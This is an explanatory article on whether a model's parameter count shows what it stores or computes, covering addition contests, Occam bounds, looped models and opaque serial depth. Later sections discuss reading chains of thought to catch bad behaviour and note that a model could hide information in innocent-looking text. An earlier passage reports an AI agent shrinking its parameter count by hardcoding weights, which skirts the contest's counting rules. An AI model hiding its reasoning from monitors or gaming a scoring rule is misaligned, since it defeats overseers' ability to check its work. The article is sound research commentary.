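On 31 July 2026, the same chamber of the Munich court largely upheld GEMA's claims against Suno, which runs an AI music generator. DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO* reports that the case concerned six well-known pieces of music, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". Suno argued that its model did not contain or store the training data, and that any similarities came from learned statistical patterns and from the way GEMA's prompts narrowed the possibilities. The court again found that the model contained reproductions.

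GEMA's prompts had supplied the original lyrics, a musical style and the title, but nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. A great many tunes fit the same lyrics, even though the notes have to fit the syllables. If the output had the original melody, most of the information needed to pick it out from the others must have come from the model.

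## Whether a model can be too small to be a lookup table

A model's size rarely shows that it hasn't stored a particular text. People also use size to argue that a model can't be looking up every correct answer it gives, because it is too small to store them all. Philosophers have discussed the extreme case of a machine that stores everything it will ever say.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines programmers storing every possible one-hour typed conversation between a person and a machine in which the machine sounds like an ordinary, sensible person. To reply, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass for a person, although it only looks things up. Block used the example to defend the view, which he called psychologism, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing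 that produces it.

A common reply is that nobody could build this machine, because the table would need a response to every plausible message. If English carries about one bit per character, there are about 2²⁶⁶, or 10⁸⁰, plausible messages of 266 characters (three or four lines), which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

This doesn't refute Block, whose claim is about what two systems could have in common in principle. But it does imply that any real machine with such a range of conversation must work in some other way. The same argument applies to neural networks:

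1. The model correctly answers questions picked at random from a very large set.
2. The set contains far more questions than the model could store answers to.
3. Therefore the model does not work by storing a separate answer to each question.

The conclusion rules out only one way of answering, and it doesn't follow that the model calculates in the way a person would.

### Sums of three, five and ten digits

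Whether a model is too small to be a lookup table depends on the size of the table. A full addition table for numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, one for each pair. The sums range from 0 to 1,998, so each takes about 11 bits to store, and the whole table takes about 11 million bits. At the measured rates of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, it would fit in a network with 3 to 5.5 million parameters. A model with billions of parameters has more than enough capacity for this table, so a perfect score on three-digit addition is no evidence that it isn't using one.

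*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) counts 10 billion distinct questions in five-digit addition, with 200,000 possible answers. The table compares these numbers with the 128 billion bits in the Llama 3.1 8B file.

| Digits in each number | Pairs | Bits per sum | Bits in the full table | Room in the Llama file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 million | 11.0 | 11 million | More than 11,000 copies |
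| 5 | 10 billion | 17.6 | 176 billion | 73% of one copy |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 34.2 | 3.4 × 10²¹ | One part in 27 billion |

The full table for five-digit addition is slightly too large for the file, but a network needs to store only half of the sums because *a + b* equals *b + a*. That half takes 88 billion bits, which would fit, so the file size doesn't rule out a lookup table. It is still about three times the model's estimated capacity of 29 billion bits, but a better training method might raise that estimate.

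With ten digits, no such trick comes close to closing the gap. If the file contained only sums, it would hold about 3.7 billion of them, and a random pair would have a 1 in 27 billion chance of being included. A program that always printed 9,999,999,999 would be right more often, because one in every 10 billion pairs adds up to that number. So a model that got even 1% of random ten-digit sums right could not be relying on a table of sums.

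### Addition with fewer than a hundred parameters

Networks far smaller than Llama can add ten-digit numbers. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a contest called AdderBoard to find the smallest transformer that can do it. An entry qualifies if it correctly adds at least 99% of 10,000 random pairs. The contest began when he asked two AI coding tools to train such a network, and they produced models with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Entrants can also set the weights by hand instead of training them. By April 2026, the smallest trained network on the board had 62 parameters, and the smallest with weights set by hand had ten.

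*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters that adds ten-digit numbers. Training started from random values and took about five minutes on one graphics processor. The network got all 10,010 test sums right, including ten chosen for difficulty. At 32 bits each, its parameters take up 1,824 bits, which is enough to store the answers to 53 such sums. Storing just the test answers would require about 343,000 bits.

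In Ganesan (2026, *Infinity Machine*), an AI agent went further and designed a five-parameter network that also got all 10,010 sums right. The network has one attention layer and a component that detects carries, and it uses the digits it has already written to help work out each carry.

These counts make the networks look simpler than they are, because the designers put part of the solution into the architecture. An earlier version of Zarechnev's network learned four numbers that encode each digit's position, and two of them came out at 3.56 and 0.17. In the later version he fixed these two in the code at 3.5 and 0.15, so they no longer count as parameters. Liu (2026) admits in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* that his own design might be "a bit cheating (overfit to the digit-addition task)".

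Ganesan's agent later cut the parameter count from five to one in two and a half minutes by turning four weights into constants in the program. Ganesan then changed the rules to count such constants, which brought the total back to five.

A size argument therefore needs the description length, which is the number of bits in a code that specifies the whole network, including whatever its designers wrote into the program. Even with the program counted, a full lookup table would not fit. According to *About the Addition Competition*, a similar contest run by the investment firm Paradigm accepts program files of up to 1 MB. A file of that size containing only sums would hold about 230,000 of the 10²⁰.

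### Familiar questions and outside help

The argument assumes that nobody knew the test questions in advance. AdderBoard's checking program uses a published random seed, so it generates the same 10,000 pairs every time. A program could get a perfect score by storing all the answers in about 43 KB. The 57 parameters are too few to hold them, but the code around the parameters might, so someone has to read the code or test the network on new pairs to rule that out.

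If the new pairs are random, the training data hardly matter, because even a billion different training sums would cover only one in every 100 billion possible pairs.

Most questions people ask a language model are not random in this way. They involve prices, round numbers and textbook exercises, many of which also occur in the training data. There are infinitely many possible mathematics problems, but a published test may contain only a few thousand, and their answers may be on the web. The argument depends on how many different questions the model is likely to face and how many of those it could have stored.

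Outside tools can also defeat the argument. A chatbot that passes a sum to a calculator program will get it right whatever the size of its network. The same problem can arise in the addition contests, because an entrant's own code converts the two numbers into tokens before the network receives them. That code could add the numbers and hide the answer in the tokens. Papailiopoulos's rules forbid input formats that encode the answer. Paradigm lists seven checks meant to exclude hardcoded tables and other tricks. They limit the length of the input and require the same pair to always produce the same tokens, but none of them obviously catches code that does the addition.

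### Small tables, estimates and rules of thumb

A network that is too small for a table of sums may still use a smaller table. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) trained networks to write the last digit of a sum first, as people do on paper. Each digit then depends on only three things, namely the two digits above it and the carry from the previous column. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations, and for each one the table has to give a digit and a new carry. This takes fewer than 900 bits, and a network that used the table ten times in a row would get all 10²⁰ sums right. (Trained networks may not work this way. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) found that accurate ones work from left to right, gradually settling which columns need a carry.)

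Such a network looks up each digit in a table and follows a procedure that connects one column to the next. The size argument shows that the network must contain something like this procedure, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining work is lookup.

For some tasks, a network can do very well by estimating from stored examples. Suppose it must decide whether two numbers below 10¹⁰ add up to at least 10¹⁰. There are 10²⁰ possible pairs, but a table based on the first two digits of each number needs only 10,000 yes-or-no entries, or 10,000 bits. Those digits determine the answer for 99% of pairs. The table is right about half the time on the other 1%, so it is about 99.5% accurate overall.

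The number of possible questions is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has to store. An exact sum is a demanding test because every digit has to be right, and an estimate would get the last few wrong. A coarse table can pass a yes/no or multiple-choice test much more easily.

A third possibility is a collection of rules of thumb, each of which works in most cases. For example, a network might decide whether to carry by looking at only the three columns to the right. It would go wrong only when a carry has to travel further, which requires three columns in a row that each add up to 9. This happens in about 0.3% of random pairs, so the network would pass a test that requires 99% accuracy.

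If the network looked at only five columns, it would fail on about one random pair in 44,000. It would have an 80% chance of a perfect score on 10,000 random pairs, yet it would get 9,999,999,999 + 1 wrong. Zarechnev points out that long carries are extremely rare among random pairs, which is why he included many of them in training. AdderBoard's ten extra test cases include the longest possible carries, so they are more useful for ruling out this kind of shortcut than the 10,000 random pairs.

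### Short descriptions and new questions

The argument has an exact version, known as the Occam bound. It says how much worse a model can do on new questions than on its training examples, if the model has a short description. For *n* training examples drawn independently from the same source and a description of *L* bits,

*error on new cases − error on training examples ≤ √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n]*

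The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, for instance, there is at most a 5% chance of drawing a set of examples for which it fails.

The derivation starts with a single model chosen before anyone has seen the examples. By luck, it may do better on the *n* examples than it would in general. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it does better by more than ε is at most *e*^(−2*n*ε²).

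Training chooses a model after seeing the examples, so it may pick one that did well by luck. But there are at most 2ᴸ models with descriptions of *L* bits. The chance that any of them does better on the examples than it would on average on new data, by more than ε, is therefore at most 2ᴸ times the chance for a single model. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

Suppose the description uses one bit per training example, enough to store the answers to *n* yes/no questions. The formula then allows a gap of at least 59 points, which guarantees nothing, since a coin toss gets half of such questions right. Guaranteeing a gap of no more than 10 points requires a description that uses at most about one bit for every 35 examples.

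The bound applies to any method of answering and, unlike the counting limit on arbitrary labels, also applies when the answers follow a pattern. It guarantees that a model with a short enough description will do almost as well on new questions as on its training examples, but the model could still be using a compressed table or a rule of thumb.

### Thirteen trained parameters

An experiment on mathematics problems comes close to meeting the bound's conditions. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 7.6 billion parameters, on 7,500 word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They left its original parameters unchanged and trained only 13 new ones, shared across layers. Each new parameter controls the strength of a fixed random adjustment to the model's weights. At 16 bits each, the 13 parameters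 take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

The model was trained with reinforcement learning, attempting each problem several times and receiving a reward when its final answer was right. It then solved 91% of a separate set of GSM8K problems, compared with 83% when the same number of parameters was trained to imitate worked solutions.

The 13 parameters can't store the answers to 7,500 problems, because they have only one bit for every 36 problems. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

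They do not calculate a guarantee, but the Occam bound makes this easy. With *L* = 208, *n* = 7,500 and δ = 0.05,

*√[(208 × 0.693 + 3.0) ÷ 15,000] ≈ 0.099*

So accuracy on new problems should be at most about 10 points below accuracy on the training problems. If we instead count all 7.6 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the formula allows a gap of more than 200,000 points, which guarantees nothing. With this number of problems, there is no guarantee once the trained part exceeds about 1,350 parameters.

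The much smaller figure is valid only if the original model is independent of the 7,500 problems. The bound considers 2²⁰⁸ possible models, each consisting of the original model and one setting of the 13 parameters. If Alibaba had already trained the original model on these problems, the other 7.6 billion parameters, which all of these models share, might already store the answers. A high score on the training problems would then be no evidence of how well a model does on new ones.

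Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen may have seen similar problems before. They also found that Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, which they say might be due to differences in architecture or earlier training.

The description must also include any choice, made after seeing the data, that affects which model the 13 parameters produce, such as the random seed that generates the fixed adjustments. Such choices usually add little to its length, and including all 32 bits of a seed would raise the gap only from 9.9 to 10.6 points. The researchers also tried seven learning rates, but this adds nothing to the description because the bound covers every setting of the 13 parameters, however training arrived at it.

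Even if the conditions hold, the bound may not show that training improved the model. The bound is calculated from accuracy on the training problems, whereas the 91% is accuracy on separate ones. If training accuracy were also 91%, the bound would guarantee about 81% on new problems. That is above one of the paper's two scores for the model before this training (76%, in the text) but well below the other (88.2%, in a table). The table takes its baselines from another group's paper, so differences in prompts or scoring may explain the discrepancy.

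You don't need to count parameters if you can test the model on problems that played no part in its training. The term for description length then drops out of the formula. With 1,000 such problems, the model's true accuracy is at most 3.9 points below its score, with the same 95% confidence, whether it has 13 parameters or 7.6 billion. The Occam bound is most useful when the only results available come from the training data.

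### Guarantees with more data

Zhu, Alur and Kang (July 2026) used a related bound to obtain stronger guarantees in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Their formula has extra terms, partly because a language model may give different answers to the same question. They worked with Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

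They first used reinforcement learning to train a large set of extra parameters, then trained a much smaller set to imitate the result and rounded each of its parameters to one of five values. The bound allows this because it depends only on the description of the final model, not on how much capacity the researchers used to find it.

The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below what the compressed models scored and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. Without compression, even the smallest standard set of extra parameters for the same model gave no guarantee.

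The compressed parameters take up far more than 208 bits. For three of the tasks, the penalty for description length was 7 to 8 points, which implies roughly 6,000 to 9,000 bits. But Zhu and colleagues had at least 439,000 examples per task. With only 7,500 examples, a 7,000-bit description would have allowed a gap of 57 points.

The guarantees apply only to new questions from the same source as the training examples, and they assume that the original model had not already been trained on those examples. The general-knowledge data include well-known public tests such as MMLU, published in 2021, so Qwen3.5-4B could easily have been trained on some of the same questions. If it was, the guarantee for that task may be too high.

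### Networks too small to memorise

The Occam bound shows that a small model which fits its training examples must do well on new ones, but not that a small model will fit them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* provides some evidence on this. Its main experiments used small transformers that learned division on a clock with a prime number of hours. On such a clock, *a ÷ b* is the number that gives *a* when multiplied by *b*. For example, 1 ÷ 2 = 3 on a five-hour clock, because 2 × 3 = 6, which is one o'clock. The networks trained on half of the possible questions and were tested on the other half.

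On a 113-hour clock, the training half contains 6,328 questions, and their answers take about 43,000 bits to store. Similar networks trained on random answers stored about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to memorise the training half. The smallest networks that got nearly everything right had slightly fewer parameters than that.

Even smaller networks did badly on both halves within the training time allowed. So a network that is too small to memorise the answers won't necessarily learn the rule instead.

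The threshold is also only an estimate. At 32 bits each, 55,000 parameters have room for about 1.8 million bits, 40 times what the answers require. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that other researchers measured with random strings, 12,000 parameters would be enough.

The study's explanation for why networks with room to memorise can still learn the rule without delay is that the two processes take different amounts of time, and that whichever is faster tends to happen first. To test this, the researchers measured how many passes through the data the networks needed to fit random answers. If *f* is the share of a network's estimated capacity that those answers would take up,

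*passes needed ≈ 12.07 × e¹¹·¹ᶠ*

A network needs about 37 passes to memorise the answers if they would fill a tenth of its capacity, but about 3,100 if they would fill half. So a network with twice the capacity it needs can still be very slow to memorise, and it may learn to divide first. Grokking appears in larger networks, which memorise quickly.

The researchers then looked for the network size at which memorising and learning to divide took equally long. Across ten different clocks, this size predicted almost exactly the order of the network sizes at which grokking began, though grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. Estimated capacity alone was a worse predictor.

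## How much a network of a given size can compute

A network's parameter count doesn't determine how much it computes, because a network may use the same parameter many times for one token or rarely use it. Two recent designs separate storage from computation. *Looped models* run the same layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding parameters. *Lookup layers* add large tables of parameters but read only a few rows for each token, which adds storage with very little computation.

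### Running the same layers again

An ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a family of language models that send each token through the same layers up to four times. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers, so a token can go through 96 layers' worth of calculation.

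A repeat of the experiment with invented biographies tested whether looping increases storage. Networks of 1 to 40 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times. Looping can't raise the limit set by file size, because it doesn't change the size of the file. In this experiment, it also didn't help training use more of the available capacity.

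Looping did help networks calculate with what they had stored. In one test, a network had to work out a nested expression such as (*a* × *b*) + *c* on a 23-hour clock without writing down any steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Layers stored | Times run | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
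| 3 | 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 | 1 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 | 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

The 12-layer network does as much calculation as the looped ones and has more parameters, yet it got only 34.8% of the longest expressions right. The network can't be too small, because if we copied the two layers of the best two-layer network into it six times, it would do the same calculation as that network and score 78%. Training therefore failed to find parameter values that would have worked better. An evaluator who saw only the 34.8% score might easily have blamed the architecture.

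Looped networks also needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions that chain three stored facts, of the type "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?"

### Adding parameters that do very little work

Every language model has one lookup table, the token table, and reads one row from it for each token. Lookup layers add more such tables inside the network.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a design from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Peking University. Engram takes the last few tokens, such as the pieces of a name, and converts them by a fixed formula into row numbers in a large table. The network fetches those rows and scales their content according to the wider context. It fetches the same number of rows however long the table is. In one experiment, the researchers attached tables with up to 13 billion parameters to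 a model with 3 billion, of which 568 million were active for each token. As the table grew, the model's loss on unseen text kept falling, while the calculation per token did not increase.

*L3* (Tseng and De Sa, 2026) gives each entry in the vocabulary its own set of up to 512 rows in a table. Adding two such layers raised a model from 2.6 to 7 billion parameters and improved its predictions. The model still used about 2.6 billion parameters per token, and it ran almost as fast as before (772 tokens per second instead of 776) with the tables held in the computer's ordinary memory. Neither paper measures how many bits these tables hold. The tables increase the amount a model can store, but we don't know how much more it does store.

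Tables can't replace the rest of the network. Cheng and colleagues kept the total and active parameter counts fixed and varied how they split the inactive parameters between tables and experts. The best models had 20% to 25% of those parameters in tables, and models with much more than that did worse.

A larger version with 27 billion parameters beat a mixture-of-experts model of the same total and active size by 5.0 points on a set of reasoning tasks and by 3.4 points on a broad test of knowledge. Cheng and colleagues explain that an ordinary transformer uses several early layers to assemble familiar names and phrases. If a table supplies these directly, more layers are left for everything else. Extra storage can therefore save steps of calculation, at least where the same patterns recur.

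Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, tried both ideas in a small model with 12 layers and about 200 million parameters. Letting each layer repeat up to three times reduced the bits needed to encode each byte of mathematical text from 2.16 to 1.69, while a 36-layer model that did the same amount of calculation needed 1.80. The 36-layer model did better on commonsense questions, scoring 52.3% against the looped model's 50.1%. These results fit the idea that loops help with calculation and extra parameters help with knowledge.

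The results for added memory are less clear. One version with memory banks raised the looped model's commonsense score to 51.1%. Two other versions, which differed from the first only in how far the gates to the memory were open at the start of training, scored 47.2% and 48.1%, lower than the looped model without memory.

### What limits a single pass

Each active parameter typically takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A forward pass through Llama 3.1 8B therefore takes about 15 billion operations per token, plus some for attention, whose number grows with the length of the text. gpt-oss-120b has 5.1 billion active parameters, so it takes about 10 billion operations per token.

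Width limits how much information one layer can pass to the next. Llama represents each token as 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, so a layer can pass at most 65,536 bits per token.

The tightest constraint is usually the number of operations that have to happen one after another. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but most of them can happen at the same time. Adding the numbers in pairs, then the 512 results in pairs, and so on, gives the total in ten rounds. A transformer is good at this kind of work because it does a huge number of operations in parallel, though it does far fewer in sequence.

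A problem that looks sequential may be solvable in parallel. The first section mentioned an evaluator who believes that a 32-layer network can't carry out a hundred dependent steps of arithmetic before its first output token. If the steps are additions, adding the numbers in pairs takes only seven rounds. Even a mixture of additions and multiplications by known numbers can be shortened, because "multiply by 3 and add 2" followed by "multiply by 5 and add 1" is the same as "multiply by 15 and add 11". The evaluator would have to show that the task has no such shortcut.

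Zhu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for looped networks. The task is to decide whether you can get from one point on a map to another by following links. A network that followed one link per loop would need 1,000 loops for a route of 1,000 links. Their network works on the routes between all pairs of points at once and roughly doubles the length of the routes it has found in each loop, so the number of loops grows only as the logarithm of the distance. However, larger maps require a wider network, because each token needs two numbers for every point on the map. The proof uses simpler components than those in a practical language model.

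### Theorems about ever-longer inputs

In complexity theory, a circuit is a network of elementary operations, called gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) summarises several results that use circuits to show what a transformer can't do in one pass. In one of these, Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2022) showed that threshold circuits of constant depth can compute whatever a "saturated" transformer can. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and checks whether enough of them are on, so it can decide a majority vote in one step.

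For an input of length *n*, results of this kind limit the depth to a constant or to a multiple of log *n*, depending on the assumptions. The choice of gates matters because gates with two inputs need log₂ *n* rounds even to add *n* numbers.

How much a network can compute also depends on the precision of its numbers. The √*N* constructions packed a whole list into one extremely long number. If a network could process such a number in a single step, the step count would no longer limit how much work it did. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that every number has the same fixed number of bits, and say that a network with far higher precision than usual would need a separate analysis.

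These theorems concern what happens as the input grows without limit. If a task needs more and more sequential steps as its input gets longer, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that must answer immediately will fail beyond some length. The theorems don't give that length, which might be 50 tokens or might exceed the longest input the model can accept, so they don't show that Llama 3.1 8B will fail on any specific problem.

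They also leave open which tasks need so many steps. One candidate is planning a series of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. Complexity theorists expect that circuits of depth log *n* can't solve this problem in general, based on a widely believed but unproven conjecture.

### Counting the steps in a particular network

To get a number for an actual model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something a person can read. They count each operation as one step. An operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding *n* numbers by the pairing method takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up.

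Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output:

1. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 2.
2. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies the four results by weights (1 step), adds them up (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
3. The output neuron multiplies the four new results by weights (1 step) and adds them up (2 steps), which makes 3.

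The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network does 47 operations in all, but most of them run in parallel.

Widening a network adds many parameters but very little depth. If each hidden layer had 1,024 neurons instead of four, the number of weights would rise from 24 to about a million, but the depth would rise only from 9 to 25, because each sum would take ten steps instead of two.

The same method works for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The 1B model has 26 layers. In 22 of them, each token can attend only to a window of 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 169 steps:

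- 71 for attention
- 28 for the feed-forward block
- 68 for four rescaling operations that keep the numbers in a suitable range
- 2 for adding the results to the running total

The other four layers attend to the whole text and take 181 steps each at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Looking up the input token takes 19 steps, and the final rescaling and output take 29. The total is

*19 + 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 29 = 4,490*

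| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Depth follows the number of layers much more closely than it follows parameter count.

All these figures are upper bounds. The true depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, and finding that circuit is generally intractable. Any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, so the researchers used the one given by the network's own design. They also wrote a program that calculates the bounds automatically, and its bounds were about 28% higher than those they worked out by hand.

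The program's first results suggested that mixture-of-experts models are shallower than dense ones, but the models compared also differed in layer count and text length. The program gave 4,096 steps for a mixture-of-experts design with 91 billion parameters and 28 layers, measured on texts of 512 tokens. It gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers and was measured on texts of 128,000 tokens. In later figures for Gemma 4, the mixture-of-experts model has the higher bound. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for the dense model with 31 billion.

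### Why the circuit can't be too large

The definition has to limit the size of the circuit, because otherwise a large enough lookup table would make any calculation count as shallow. Suppose a network takes a 100-bit input and works on it for a million steps, each of which depends on the one before. A circuit that stored the answer to every possible input could compute the same function in about 100 steps, so without a size limit the network's depth would count as about 100. But the table would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰.

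Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by requiring the size of the circuit to be *polynomial* in the number of parameters, so it can grow as a fixed power of that number but not exponentially. This condition is standard for a family of networks of increasing size, but it doesn't set a definite limit for a single model, because any finite circuit is within some polynomial. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) set the limit at 10²⁶ gates, which is far more than a practical model needs but far too few to build the table.

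### What counts as readable

In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens, so the opaque depth is the depth of one forward pass. DiffusionGemma, a text model that Google adapted from Gemma 4, instead starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Each round passes the next one the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the tokens to which the model assigns high probability there.

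A person can read the tokens but not the lists of numbers. If we treat the lists as unreadable, all 48 rounds count as one opaque computation, and Engels and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 608,016 steps. That is 28.6 times the figure for the Gemma 4 model that DiffusionGemma is based on. If we treat the lists as readable, the bound is 23,571 steps, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure.

The larger figure is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds. Some evidence also supports the smaller one. When the researchers removed all tokens from the lists except those to which the model gave a probability above 3%, it did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. The remaining tokens were mostly guesses at the final text, at the same or a nearby position. The researchers warn that these results depend on how Google designed and trained the model,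 and that other models of this type could be much harder to interpret.

Researchers disagree about what counts as readable reasoning. Some experimental models pass on a blend of several possible tokens at each reasoning step instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count these blends as readable, since the tokens keep their ordinary meanings. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because a sum of several tokens is a kind of input that was absent from the model's original training and has no clear equivalent in language.

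Their standard depends on how the developer built and trained the model, so it can be applied before training starts. A token counts as readable if the model first learned to use it by imitating material that people understand, and if nobody has since changed the set of tokens or turned them into a code for something else. It still counts as readable after ordinary later training, even if that training makes the model's reasoning illegible in practice.

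By this measure, depth has grown slowly in open-weight models in recent years. Closed models are harder to check, but Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He made the statement after people raised concerns about Astra's architecture.

### Writing the steps down

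A model can perform many more steps in sequence if it writes out its reasoning before answering (*chain of thought*). Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the last layer's results can reach the first layer. If Gemma 3 1B writes 1,000 tokens, it can perform up to about 4.5 million steps in sequence, with at most 4,490 in a row that don't pass through a written token.

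Very little information can return from the last layer to the first. It returns only through the chosen token, and Gemma's vocabulary has 262,144 entries, so each choice can carry at most 18 bits. The last layer produces 1,152 numbers for each token, which at 16 bits each could carry about 18,000 bits. Each layer in a later pass can also use internal results from earlier passes, but only those from lower layers, so this doesn't let a calculation restart from the first layer.

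Some experimental models feed the last layer's numbers straight back in as input instead of choosing a token. A thousand rounds of this would give the same 4.5 million steps without producing any text to read in between. The parameter count would hardly change.

Because opaque depth is limited, an ordinary model facing a task that needs more sequential steps than one pass allows has to do part of the work through the tokens it writes. This is why safety researchers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading chains of thought. But the limit doesn't ensure that the text explains the calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a readable token is only a snapshot of the work in progress, and that in theory a model could learn to hide information in innocent-looking text.

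### Steps available and steps used

A bound of 4,490 steps overstates the number of reasoning steps a model carries out, because many of the steps are routine. In the layers described above, rescaling alone accounts for 68 of every 169 steps. The model also has to learn during training to use the steps that aren't routine.

Ouro's 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained to run its layers up to four times. It scored 50.3% on the 2025 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition, when it ran them four times, and 24.3% when it ran them eight times, although that gave it twice as many steps.

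The number of loops a network uses for a task can depend more on its training than on the task. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, trained small looped networks on invented biographies and measured how much of each answer they could read from the network's internal state after every loop. With biographies of 100,000 people, a network built for four loops had almost all of the final information available after about 3.8 loops. A network built for eight loops took about 6.7 loops to reach the same point, although it had no more facts to store.

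The researchers then trained networks to give the answer after every loop instead of only after the last. In all eight versions they tested, nearly all the information was available after the first loop. Someone who watched the earlier eight-loop network could have concluded that recalling a fact takes six or seven loops, when one was enough.

Other networks do depend on their loops. Massoli and colleagues also studied one that follows chains of up to 13 stored facts, and found that the intermediate names became readable in the right order as the network looped. When they swapped one of these names inside the network for another, the later names and the final answer changed to match. Counting the network's available steps would not have shown this dependence.

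### Parameter count as a guide to ability

Larger models are usually more capable than smaller ones of the same design, but size is not a reliable way to compare models with different designs. Tseng and De Sa report results for models with and without lookup layers. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Design | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Perplexity |
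|---|---|---|---|
| With lookup layers | 5.2 billion | 0.8 billion | 19.59 |
| Dense | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 18.83 |
| With lookup layers | 4.6 billion | 1.5 billion | 16.72 |
| Dense | 2.6 billion | 2.6 billion | 15.43 |
| With lookup layers | 7 billion | 2.6 billion | 14.51 |

The model with 5.2 billion parameters did worse than the one with 1.5 billion. The number of parameters used per token predicts the models' ranking much better than total parameter count does, and lookup layers improve performance at each level of parameters used per token. Differences in training may explain part of this pattern, because the models that used more parameters per token also trained on more text (about 10, 20 and 30 billion tokens at the three levels).

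Ouro shows the opposite mismatch. Its developers report that the 1.4-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 71.6% on a set of olympiad problems, close to the 73.2% scored by Qwen3-4B, a conventional model with about 4 billion parameters. The 2.6-billion-parameter version scored 76.4%, against 75.3% for Qwen3-8B. The developers describe these results as a two- to threefold gain in efficiency per parameter.

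Looping the smaller Ouro model's 1.4 billion parameters four times takes about as much arithmetic per token as one pass through 5.6 billion, which is more than Qwen3-4B needs. By the same reckoning, the larger Ouro model uses as much computation as a 10-billion-parameter model to match one with 8 billion, so neither model saves computation per token. The models compared were also trained on different data, so the comparisons can't show how much of the result is due to looping. But they show that a model with 1.4 billion parameters can compete with one almost three times its size, and that judging it by its parameter count would underestimate it.

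## What a model's answers reveal about how much it stores

Small models can match much larger ones on reasoning tests, so a reasoning score is a poor guide to size. Recall of obscure facts that no one can deduce, such as the year a provincial university opened, should be a better guide. Right answers may show what a model has stored, but missing answers don't necessarily mean there are gaps in its memory, nor do false answers necessarily mean its memory is full.

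### From right answers to a parameter count

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Li, attempts to estimate the size of closed models from their answers to factual questions. The test has 1,400 short questions, 200 at each of seven levels of obscurity. The public database Wikidata is the source of 557 questions, which ask, for example, when a particular bridge opened. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system or colleague connected with their work.

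Li set the levels by giving the questions to six models of increasing ability. A question belongs to level three, for example, if the third model could answer it and the second could not. The top level holds the questions that none of the six could answer. A model's score is its average over the seven levels.

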